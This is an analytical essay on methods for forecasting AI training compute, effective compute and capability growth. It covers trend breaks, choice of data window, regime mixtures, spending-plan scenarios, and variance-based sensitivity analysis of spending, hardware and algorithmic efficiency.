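Epoch AI compared the curves by backtesting each one, adding one observation at a time, and ranked them mainly by their forecast errors up to six months ahead.

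The pair of lines did best on the first three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the upward curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI could not determine the new growth rate precisely. A forecaster can conclude that progress sped up, but not what growth rate to extrapolate over four years.

WeirdML V2 showed no break, and a single line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that the test may not reward what developers have recently trained for, since models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The other explanation is that the series has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to establish an earlier growth rate to compare with the new one. The failure to find a break is therefore weak evidence that growth was stable.

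The positive results also have limits. The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. Epoch AI tested its ranking by dropping observations to see whether another curve would rank first, and describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test. It also chose the split between reasoning and other models with hindsight. The finding is consistent with the possible speed-up in algorithmic progress, but it does not show that the growth rate of training compute changed.

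### How much old data to keep

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that discarding all data from before a trend changed can make forecasts worse, even if the forecaster is sure that growth shifted, say, four years ago. The older data bias the estimate towards the previous growth rate, but they also reduce random error, and that reduction can outweigh the bias.

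Take ten yearly changes before the break and four after it, with K, the yearly standard deviation, at 0.25 OOM throughout. If the forecaster uses only the recent data, the estimated growth rate has a mean squared error of

K² ÷ 4 = 0.0625 ÷ 4 = 0.0156

If the forecaster averages all 14 changes, the random part falls to 0.0625 ÷ 14 = 0.0045. But ten of the 14 come from the old regime, so the estimate is off by 10/14 of the shift:

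K² ÷ 14 + (10/14 × shift)²

If the trend shifts by 0.25 OOM a year, keeping the old data gives an error of 0.036, more than twice the error from using recent data alone. If it shifts by 0.10 OOM a year, the error is 0.0096, and keeping the old data is better. The two methods have equal error when the shift is about 0.15 OOM a year, equivalent to growth slowing from 5x to 3.6x a year.

That tie equals K × √(1/10 + 1/4), the standard error of the difference between the two average growth rates, so old data make the forecast worse once the true shift exceeds one standard error. Even when the date of the change is known, a test at the 5% level needs an estimated difference of about 2.2 standard errors, or 0.32 OOM a year, to find a significant break. True shifts between 0.15 and 0.32 OOM a year therefore damage a forecast that uses all the data, but the test will usually miss them, so the lack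 of a significant break is a poor reason to keep the whole record.

Pesaran and Timmermann find that, in general, data from before a break are more useful if the shift is small, if the series became more variable at the break, or if few observations have accumulated since. Compute series usually meet the last condition.

Dropping old data also widens the range. With 14 changes and no break, the 90% range for a four-year forecast extended a factor of 8.6 either way. With growth estimated from four changes and K known, the factor is 15. If the forecaster also estimates K from those four changes alone, the range must use Student's t distribution, and the factor rises to 46. Forecasters often don't need to estimate K from the new data alone. If only the growth rate shifted, the old years are still good evidence of variability, and measuring K around each period's own average lowers the factor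 to 18.

### Weights instead of a cut-off

A forecaster can also keep all the data and give the older years less weight. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives the best weights for a single break of known date and size, with one weight for every year before the break and another for every year after it. For a shift of 0.25 OOM in the example, each recent change gets a weight of 20% and each old one 1.9%. For a shift of 0.10 OOM, the weights are 13% and 4.9%, so the ten old years together get almost half the total weight.

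In practice nobody knows the size of the shift, and the date is often unknown too. Two simpler methods work without either. The first averages the growth rates from windows of every length, which in this example range from the last three changes to all 14. The second gives older changes less weight, reducing it by a fixed percentage for each year further back (20% here). The table shows the results of all five methods for the example.

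| Method | Squared error, no shift | Shift of 0.10 | Shift of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last four changes only | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| All 14 changes | 0.0045 | 0.0096 | 0.036 |
| Average of all windows | 0.0066 | 0.0086 | 0.019 |
| Weights falling 20% a year | 0.0076 | 0.0090 | 0.017 |
| Best weights, date and size known | 0.0045 | 0.0080 | 0.0127 |

The two simple methods come close to the best result for the small shift and avoid most of the error caused by the larger one, but they do badly when the shift is very large. At 0.50 OOM a year, using weights that fall 20% a year gives an error of 0.044, nearly three times the error from using only the last four changes.

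Declining weights also suit a growth rate that drifts a little every year instead of changing abruptly. By Pesaran and colleagues' formula for long series, a decline of 20% a year is right if the yearly drift in the underlying growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.22 × K, or about 0.06 OOM.

Econometricians disagree about whether complicated methods for handling breaks in a trend are worth using. Hansen interprets Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations as showing that such methods help little. He advises forecasters to test for a break, estimate its date, use only the data after it, and apply economic judgement. But when Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP for nine industrial economies over 1994–2009, methods that relied on estimated break dates performed poorly. Weights that allowed for an unknown break date gave the largest improvement over weighting all years equally.

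The size of the break explains much of the disagreement. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations with 100 observations, when a single small break came after observation 25, the estimated break point averaged observation 16, and averaging forecasts across windows worked best. Larger breaks were easier to date, and testing for a break first then gave better forecasts. A compute series has about 15 observations, so its break dates will usually be less certain than in either case. Averaging across windows or giving older data less weight is the safer default. Cutting the series at the break makes sense when the shift is large and has a known cause, such as a change in how developers train models.

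### When the recent data are a spurt

All these methods favour recent years, which may be the unusual ones. At the start of 2024, a forecaster who trusted only the latest year of Nvidia's AI sales would have projected at least 16-fold growth over two years. Sales growth after that was 70% a year, which compounds to 2.9x over two years. Pesaran and Timmermann acknowledge that if a series breaks away from its old growth rate and later returns to it, the early data are more useful than the recent data. Pesaran and colleagues find that after several breaks, the best weights may even favour an earlier period over the current one.

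Farmer and Lafond's data on other technologies support this objection, since longer windows gave smaller forecast errors. The results were similar with windows of up to 35 years, though only five technologies had records that long.

Still, forecasts based on long windows can fail badly when whatever drove the earlier growth has stopped, as with training time once runs reach the longest length that makes economic sense. The forecaster should ask what caused the change and whether that cause will last. Growth from a wave of first-time buyers or a switch to a new chip generation will end. Growth from a new training method may continue, although the first large gain might not recur.

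If it is unclear which regime will continue, the range should include both. Suppose growth was 0.45 OOM a year for ten years and 0.70 for the last four, with K at 0.25. A forecaster can assign a probability to the recent regime, calculate a four-year forecast distribution for each regime, and mix the two distributions, using that probability as the recent regime's weight.

| Probability that the recent growth rate lasts | 90% range for growth over four years |
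|---|---|
| 100% | 43x to 9,200x |
| 90% | 27x to 8,500x |
| 70% | 15x to 6,900x |

A 30% chance of returning to the old rate lowers the bottom of the range by a factor of almost three but the top by only a quarter. Averaging the two growth rates into one would move the centre without adding the uncertainty about which rate will hold. The probabilities are judgements, so a forecaster should publish them and show the result for more than one set.

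### Allowing for a future break

A mixture of past regimes covers a return to an earlier growth rate, but the next change may bring a rate not seen before. For example, forecasters who used only years of falling GPU rents had no rising regime to include when rents began to rise. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no break occurs in the forecast period, and note that a forecaster who drops this assumption has to consider the distribution from which the new growth rate will come.

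A rough allowance is easy to calculate. Suppose that each year has a 10% chance of a shift in the growth rate, and that shifts average zero with a standard deviation of 0.25 OOM a year. In a four-year forecast, a shift in the first year affects all four years, one in the second year affects three, and so on. The added variance is

0.10 × 0.25² × (4² + 3² + 2² + 1²) = 0.188

Adding this to the earlier forecast variance of 0.321 widens the 90% range from a factor of 8.6 either way to about 15. The factor rises only from 2.7 to 2.8 at one year, but from 50 to more than 1,000 at ten years, so a ten-year range depends mostly on the assumed frequency and size of breaks. These factors are calculated as if the errors were normally distributed, which is an approximation because most futures contain no break and a few contain a large one.

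The allowance should not count the same breaks twice. If the forecaster measured K across a past break, or took the range from past forecast errors that include breaks, the range's width already reflects some of the risk of another break.

### Limits and company plans

Company plans can sometimes reveal a limit that the industry has yet to reach and that therefore doesn't show in past growth. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, about 3x a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity would grow 2.5x a year instead of reaching 17 gigawatts at the past rate.

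One company's two-year plan is weak evidence of a slowdown, and other figures suggest the opposite. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Plans can also change quickly. Companies have reasons to present ambitious plans to investors, so a plan below the trend is probably stronger evidence against extrapolation than a plan above the trend is for it.

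The total supply of chips sets a firmer limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two companies start with 20%, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's total grows 3x. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. At those rates, they would have all of it after 5.6 years and could then grow no faster than the total. A ten-year forecast at 4x a year would be 3.5 times too high even if world supply kept tripling every year.

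Growth in world supply may slow as well. Epoch AI expects yearly capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026. Once the leading developers can no longer gain share of that supply, growth of 4x a year would require this spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Growth could still slow gradually rather than stop suddenly, because constant spending would add chips every year.

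### Replacing past growth with a spending plan

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) shows how much such a slowdown could matter. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, using OpenAI's compute projections instead of past compute growth.

Their model has three parts. First, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Second, algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, and its growth rate settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Third, training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute. Since both the time horizon and research compute had grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional:

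future horizon growth = past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth × future compute growth

All the growth rates here are logarithmic, so if compute growth slowed from 4x to 2x a year, the rate would halve and the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

One projection of future compute is based on OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly.

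In the model, AI then reaches 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive in 2030, and one due in 2032 would arrive in 2036.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share a training method. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They do not regard this as decisive. Allowing for the levelling off lengthened the projected delays, from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50% reliability. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, since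 halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

The assumption about research matters more. In the main model, experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, so AI systems cannot speed up research by doing more of the work. This rules out a feedback loop in which better software alone produces still better software. If such a loop began, the forecast delays would no longer apply.

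The assumption that past growth was steady has also become less secure, because Epoch AI later found an acceleration in three measures, including METR's time horizon. If the horizon sped up without a matching rise in compute growth, the ratio in the formula is not constant. Using a ratio from the recent, faster period would move more milestones to before the slowdown and so shorten their delays.

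The spending path is a single projection from one company, OpenAI, with no range around it. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, so it is best used as one regime in a mixture. A forecaster could run the model once with past compute growth and once with the planned path, then weight the two results by how closely OpenAI's earlier plans matched what it spent.

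## How new ranges change the sensitivity results

The four-year forecast below combines the ranges for spending, hardware and algorithms. It starts from the 100-day run of 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and multiplies that figure by growth in spending and price-performance to get training compute, then by growth in algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. Spending here means amortised cost, which already reflects the length of the run. Utilisation stays constant.

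| Input | Growth a year, low to high | Swing after four years | Width (OOM) | Width squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.0–2.9x | 4.4 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Hardware, trend since 2023 | 1.36–1.66x | 2.2 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Hardware, slow and fast periods | 1.06–2x | 12.7 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.8–5.3x | 75 | 1.88 | 3.52 |

The example is only an illustration, because the ranges have different coverage levels. The spending range and the narrower hardware range are 90% confidence intervals for a trend. The wider hardware range has no probability attached, and the algorithmic range is a spread of published estimates.

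### Spending and hardware

At the central rates of 2.4x a year for spending and 1.49x for price-performance, training compute grows 164-fold in four years, to 4.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Moving spending alone from its low to its high value raises the forecast from 2.4 × 10²⁸ to 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the narrower hardware range, moving price-performance alone raises it from 3.4 × 10²⁸ to 7.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Spending therefore has the larger effect, with a high forecast 4.4 times the low one, compared with 2.2 times for price-performance.

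A forecaster can also calculate how much each input contributes to the total uncertainty. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the variances of independent inputs add. If all the ranges have the same coverage and distribution shape, each input's variance is proportional to the square of its width in OOM. Spending therefore accounts for 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.12), or about 78% of the variance.

The combined range is √(0.42 + 0.12) = 0.73 OOM wide, a high-to-low ratio of 5.4. Knowing future spending exactly would reduce that ratio to 2.2, while knowing future price-performance exactly would reduce it only to 4.4, so research on spending would narrow the forecast much more.

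Raising the hardware swing from 2.2 to 12.7 reverses this ranking. Spending now accounts for about a quarter of the variance and hardware for the rest, although the spending data, the model and the central forecast are unchanged.

### Whether the reversal survives the horizon rule

The wider hardware range breaks the rule that a forecaster should measure variation over spans as long as the forecast, because the slow and fast periods in Epoch AI's data each lasted only about 18 months.

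If slow and fast periods alternate, four-year growth varies by a ratio of only 1.9, and spending accounts for 84% of the variance. But the ratio of 1.9 covers only the timing of the fast periods. The random-walk formula, which also allows for future shocks, gave a ratio of about 7. With that range, hardware still accounts for the largest share of the variance, at 63%.

That comparison is unfair to spending, because its swing of 4.4 covers only the uncertainty in the past trend. The same formula can supply a forecast range for spending. The costs that Cottier and colleagues estimated run from late 2015 to the end of 2023, which gives about eight yearly changes, so the variance of a four-year forecast is

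K² × (4 + 4² ÷ 8) = 6K²

The 90% range for spending reaches a ratio of 7 when K, the standard deviation of yearly growth, is 0.105 OOM. Spending ranks first if its growth varies more than that, which it probably does. For example, growth in Nvidia's AI sales fell by at least 0.37 OOM after the 2023 boom. But those are sales to the whole industry, and the cost of the largest training runs may have grown more smoothly, so the last row below uses a cautious K of 0.15.

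| Hardware ratio | Spending ratio | Spending's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (trend only) | 4.4 (trend only) | 78% |
| 12.7 (18-month rates held for four years) | 4.4 (trend only) | 26% |
| 1.9 (alternating periods) | 4.4 (trend only) | 84% |
| 7 (with future shocks) | 4.4 (trend only) | 37% |
| 7 (with future shocks) | 16 (with future shocks) | 67% |

The reversal therefore probably does not hold, although hardware accounts for a third of the variance, up from 22% in the first calculation.

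### Adding algorithmic efficiency

With the original hardware range, algorithmic efficiency accounts for 3.52 ÷ (0.42 + 0.12 + 3.52), or about 87%, of the variance in the effective compute forecast. Spending accounts for 10% and hardware for 3%. If efficiency grows 3x a year, the central forecast is that effective compute grows about 13,000-fold in four years.

The two obvious ways to combine the ranges give very different results. If the inputs are independent, the combined width is √4.06 = 2.01 OOM, a ratio of about 100, and effective compute grows between 1,300-fold and 135,000-fold. If the forecaster instead sets all three inputs low and then all three high, growth ranges from 575-fold to 424,000-fold, a ratio of about 740.

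If three independent inputs each have a 90% range, the wider range covers more than 90% of outcomes. Each input has a 5% chance of exceeding the top of its range, so the chance that all three do is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If the distributions are normal on a logarithmic scale, the ratio of 740 corresponds to a coverage of about 98%. A forecaster who labels this range "90%" overstates the uncertainty.

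Better information about algorithms would help far more than better information about the other inputs:

| Input known exactly | Ratio that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 103 |
| Hardware | 96 |
| Spending | 81 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 5.4 |

These figures depend on how we interpret the range of 1.8–5.3x. If the rate varies independently from year to year, the ratio drops from 75 to 8.7 and algorithms account for 62% of the variance. The range of 3–20x a year for efficiency at the frontier, which has a ratio of about 2,000, would raise algorithms' share to 95%.

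Algorithms rank first in all three cases, but only because the spending and hardware ranges leave out future shocks. With ratios of 16 for spending and 7 for hardware, algorithms account for 62% of the variance if their ratio is 75. If their ratio is 8.7, they account for 29%, behind spending at 48%.

### What one-at-a-time analysis misses

A one-at-a-time analysis of these three inputs would produce swings of 4.4, 2.2 and 75 but would never test a forecast with two inputs away from their central values. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how much this leaves out. If the ranges of three inputs form the sides of a cube, moving each input alone from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie within a sphere inside the cube that fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent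 sphere fills 0.25% of the space.

Sensitivity analyses often vary only one input at a time. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. Among the sensitivity analyses whose method was clear, 42% varied one input at a time. That is adequate for a linear model, but only 7% of the papers had a clearly linear model.

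The worked example is linear in logarithms, so varying one input at a time is enough to rank the inputs, as long as the forecaster combines the resulting swings correctly. In FLOP, however, the inputs interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of another. Raising four-year spending growth from 16x to 71x adds 187 times the starting compute if price-performance is at its low value, and 416 times if it is at its high value. On a logarithmic scale, the same change adds 0.65 OOM in both cases.

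In forecasts with thresholds, inputs interact even after taking logarithms. In Epoch AI's projection of model counts, the first models above 10²⁸ FLOP appear in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median scenario and 2029 in the conservative one. A one-at-a-time analysis of the 2027 count would vary the total number of models released that year while holding investment at its median. The count would stay at zero, so the total would appear to have no effect, even though it would affect the count if investment were aggressive.

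### Variance-based indices

Global methods avoid this problem by varying all the inputs together. The most common measure is the first-order sensitivity index. Karl Pearson proposed it in 1905 as a measure of dependence between variables, and the mathematician Ilya Sobol' developed it for sensitivity analysis in 1993. For spending, the calculation has three steps:

1. Fix spending at one value and average the forecast over all the values of the other inputs.
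2. Repeat this for every value of spending, weighted by its probability.
3. Divide the variance of those averages by the total variance of the forecast.

The first-order index for spending is the share of the forecast's variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster knew spending exactly. It leaves out interactions between spending and the other inputs. The total index includes them, because it measures the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every input except spending is known. The difference between the two indices is the contribution of those interactions.

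The next table treats each range as a 90% range of a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale.

| Input | Either index, forecast in OOM | First-order index, forecast in FLOP | Total index, forecast in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 10% | 4% | 21% |
| Hardware | 3% | 1% | 7% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 87% | 73% | 95% |

In OOM, the two indices are equal and match the shares calculated from squared widths. In FLOP, the first-order indices add up to 78%, and interactions between inputs account for the other 22%. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction is counted once for every input involved. The inputs rank in the same order in all three columns, but spending's share ranges from 4% to 21%. A forecaster who publishes indices therefore has to state whether the forecast is in OOM or FLOP.

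Forecasters still need good ranges when they use these methods. In a 2017 preprint of the review, Saltelli and colleagues list desirable properties of a sensitivity measure, including the ability to reflect an input's range and the shape of its distribution. Any index with that property will change when the forecaster chooses a different distribution. The table below compares spending with the wider hardware range, whose low and high values stay at 1.06x and 2x a year throughout.

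| Distribution of hardware growth | Spending's share of variance |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the low and high values as a 90% range | 26% |
| Every value between low and high equally likely | 28% |
| Triangular, with a peak in the middle and none outside | 43% |
| Either the low or the high value, with equal probability | 11% |

All four distributions are on a logarithmic scale. The triangular one best matches what is known about hardware, because four straight years at either extreme are unlikely. Spending's share under the triangular distribution is almost four times its share in the last row.

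Even a good sensitivity index applies to only one output. In the video-generation model of Coignion and colleagues, energy per training run ranked first for the number of GPUs and for water use, data-centre overhead ranked first for electricity, and GPU lifespan ranked first for mineral depletion. In compute forecasts, rankings will probably also differ between training compute, effective compute and the number of models above a threshold.

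### When inputs move together

The first-order index has its simple meaning only if the inputs are independent. If two inputs are correlated, their combined width squared is

w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the widths in OOM and ρ is the correlation, from −1 to 1.

Chip shortages are one reason to expect a negative correlation between spending and price-performance, since developers may spend more and get less for each dollar. Memory is a likely cause of such a shortage. The Korean news site Digital Today reports an Epoch AI estimate that memory made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, with a 90% interval of 54% to 73%. At that share, a 50% rise in memory prices would raise component costs by about 32%. Chip prices might rise by less, since they also include the seller's margin.

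With a correlation of −0.5, high spending tends to coincide with expensive hardware, so the ratio for training compute falls from 5.4 to 3.6. A positive correlation is also plausible, since better chips could make investment more attractive. A correlation of +0.5 raises the ratio to 7.4.

The link between algorithmic progress and investment matters more because the ranges for both are wide. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. If capability keeps rising with effective compute, faster algorithmic progress makes the next generation of models more valuable and may attract investment. Recent history gives this some support, since algorithmic efficiency and investment have grown together. If capability levels off at some amount of effective compute, faster algorithmic progress would bring that point closer, and investment would probably slow.

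| Assumed correlations | High-to-low ratio for effective compute |
|---|---|
| None | 103 |
| Spending and price-performance −0.5 | 91 |
| Spending and algorithms +0.5 | 197 |
| Spending and algorithms −0.5 | 49 |
| Spending and price-performance −0.5, spending and algorithms +0.5 | 176 |

The correlations of 0.5 are assumptions. A dozen yearly values are too few to estimate a correlation well, and two series that both grow every year will appear correlated even if neither affects the other. A forecaster who estimates a correlation anyway should use the yearly deviations from each trend, not the levels.

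The variance also can't be divided uniquely between correlated inputs, because the term 2ρw₁w₂ belongs to both. One solution is to group the inputs and report a single share, such as one for spending and hardware together. Another is to add their common cause to the model. For example, a "chip scarcity" input that raises spending and lowers price-performance would get its own swing, and the remaining variation in the two inputs would be closer to independent.

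### Double counting

Some correlations come from the way researchers derive the inputs. Epoch AI calculated its investment trend of about 3x a year from other growth rates instead of fitting it to cost data. It divided growth in training compute (4.6x a year) by median growth in price-performance (1.3x) and run duration (1.13x), which gives 3.1x. Multiplying the three inputs together will therefore always return 4.6x, so getting that figure is not evidence that any of them is right.

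Varying such inputs separately counts the same uncertainty twice. Suppose training compute has grown 5x a year, and a forecaster divides that by price-performance growth of 1.36–1.66x to get spending growth of 3.0–3.7x. Low price-performance growth then always goes with high spending growth, and their product is always 5x. If the forecaster instead multiplies the two low values together and the two high values together, compute growth appears to range from 4.1x to 6.1x a year. After four years, the high forecast is 4.9 times the low one, and that gap comes entirely from pairing the values incorrectly. Changes in future hardware prices could still move the forecast, so the hardware range should describe future variation, not the error in the past estimate.

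Estimates of algorithmic efficiency that subtract compute growth have the same problem, since an error in the compute estimate cancels out in effective compute.

### Checking the product against observed growth

When the component rates come from separate data, their product should roughly equal the observed growth of training compute. Comparing the two shows whether the component rates are consistent with each other.

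| Components (growth a year) | Product | Observed growth | Gap after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed 1.41x, number of chips 1.69x, training time 1.53x | 3.65x | 4.17x | 1.7 |
| The same, with utilisation 1.1x | 4.0x | 4.17x | 1.2 |
| Training cost 3.5x, performance per dollar 1.49x | 5.2x | 5x | 1.2 |
| Amortised cost 2.4x, performance per dollar 1.49x | 3.6x | 5x | 3.8 |
| Purchase cost 2.5x, performance per dollar 1.49x, training time 1.4x | 5.2x | 5x | 1.2 |

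The gap in the first row comes from missing data. Epoch AI found no significant difference from the direct trend when it used only models with values for all three components. Adding the slight upward trend in utilisation also closes most of the gap, so correcting for both could overshoot.

The third row uses the current rates from Epoch AI's dashboard, which are largely consistent with each other. The fourth row is the worked example, and its gap is too large to ignore. To close it, performance per dollar would have to grow 2.1x a year, as fast as it did during the switch to Blackwell chips.

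The more likely explanation is that the cost and compute trends come from different sets of models. Multiplying the 2.4x growth in cost by the older price-performance trend of 1.33x gives 3.2x a year, close to the 3.3x that Epoch AI found for frontier compute since 2018 when it included the two AlphaGo models. The dates do not match exactly, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

For a forecast of language models, the central rate for spending should therefore be 3.5x. This raises the four-year forecast from 4.9 × 10²⁸ to 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The swings and variance shares stay the same as long as the range keeps its width on a logarithmic scale. That width comes from the older sample because the dashboard gives no interval for the 3.5x rate.

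A close match can also be accidental. The product in the last row is close to 5x, but it combines purchase costs from 2015–2023, performance per dollar from 2023–2025 and training times from language models since 2020. Purchase cost does not reflect training time, and without that term the product would be 3.7x.

### What to report

A reader can judge a sensitivity analysis only if the forecaster shows where each range came from. The table lists what to publish and gives the entries for the worked example.

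| Item | Entry for the worked example |
|---|---|
| Definition of each input | Amortised cost of the ten largest models at release; average performance per dollar of AI chips sold; efficiency as defined by several different studies |
| Estimation window | 2015–2023 for spending; 2023–2025 for hardware; mixed for algorithms |
| Horizon | Four years; the slow and fast hardware rates each lasted about 18 months |
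| Coverage | 90% for the spending and hardware trends; none for the slow and fast periods or for algorithms |
| Judgemental adjustments | K of 0.15 OOM for spending; correlations of 0.5; constant utilisation |
| Output and scale | Training compute and effective compute, in OOM |
| Rankings | Spending or hardware first for training compute, depending on the hardware range; algorithms usually first for effective compute |

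Judgemental adjustments need the most detailed documentation because readers cannot reconstruct them from the data. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may narrow their input ranges when honest ones would give an inconveniently wide result. They add that companies facing regulation tend to exaggerate uncertainty, while regulators tend to understate it. A forecaster who changes a range after seeing the output, as Epoch AI did when its first investment scenarios needed too much power, should publish the old range, the new one and the reason, so that readers can recalculate the ranking with either range. Sarma and colleagues also call for forecasts to be compared systematically with outcomes, which requires forecasters to publish the date and full range of each forecast.

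The forecaster should publish rankings for at least two estimation windows because the choice of window can determine the ranking. The following table compares training compute, treated as a single input, with the algorithmic swing of 75. All the compute intervals come from the same 2024 analysis by Epoch AI.

| Models and start of window | Compute growth a year | Swing after four years | Compute's share of variance |
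|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, 2010 | 4.9–5.7x | 1.8 | 2% |
| Frontier models, 2018 | 3.6–4.9x | 3.4 | 8% |
| Top language models, mid-2020 | 3.1–7.3x | 31 | 39% |
| Notable models, February 2022 | 1.5–11.8x | 3,800 | 78% |

Most of the increase comes from having less data, not from more variable growth. The group of models also changes between rows, so the window is not the only cause. Algorithms rank first in the top three rows, and training compute ranks first in the last. A forecaster who published only one row would not show readers that the ranking could change.
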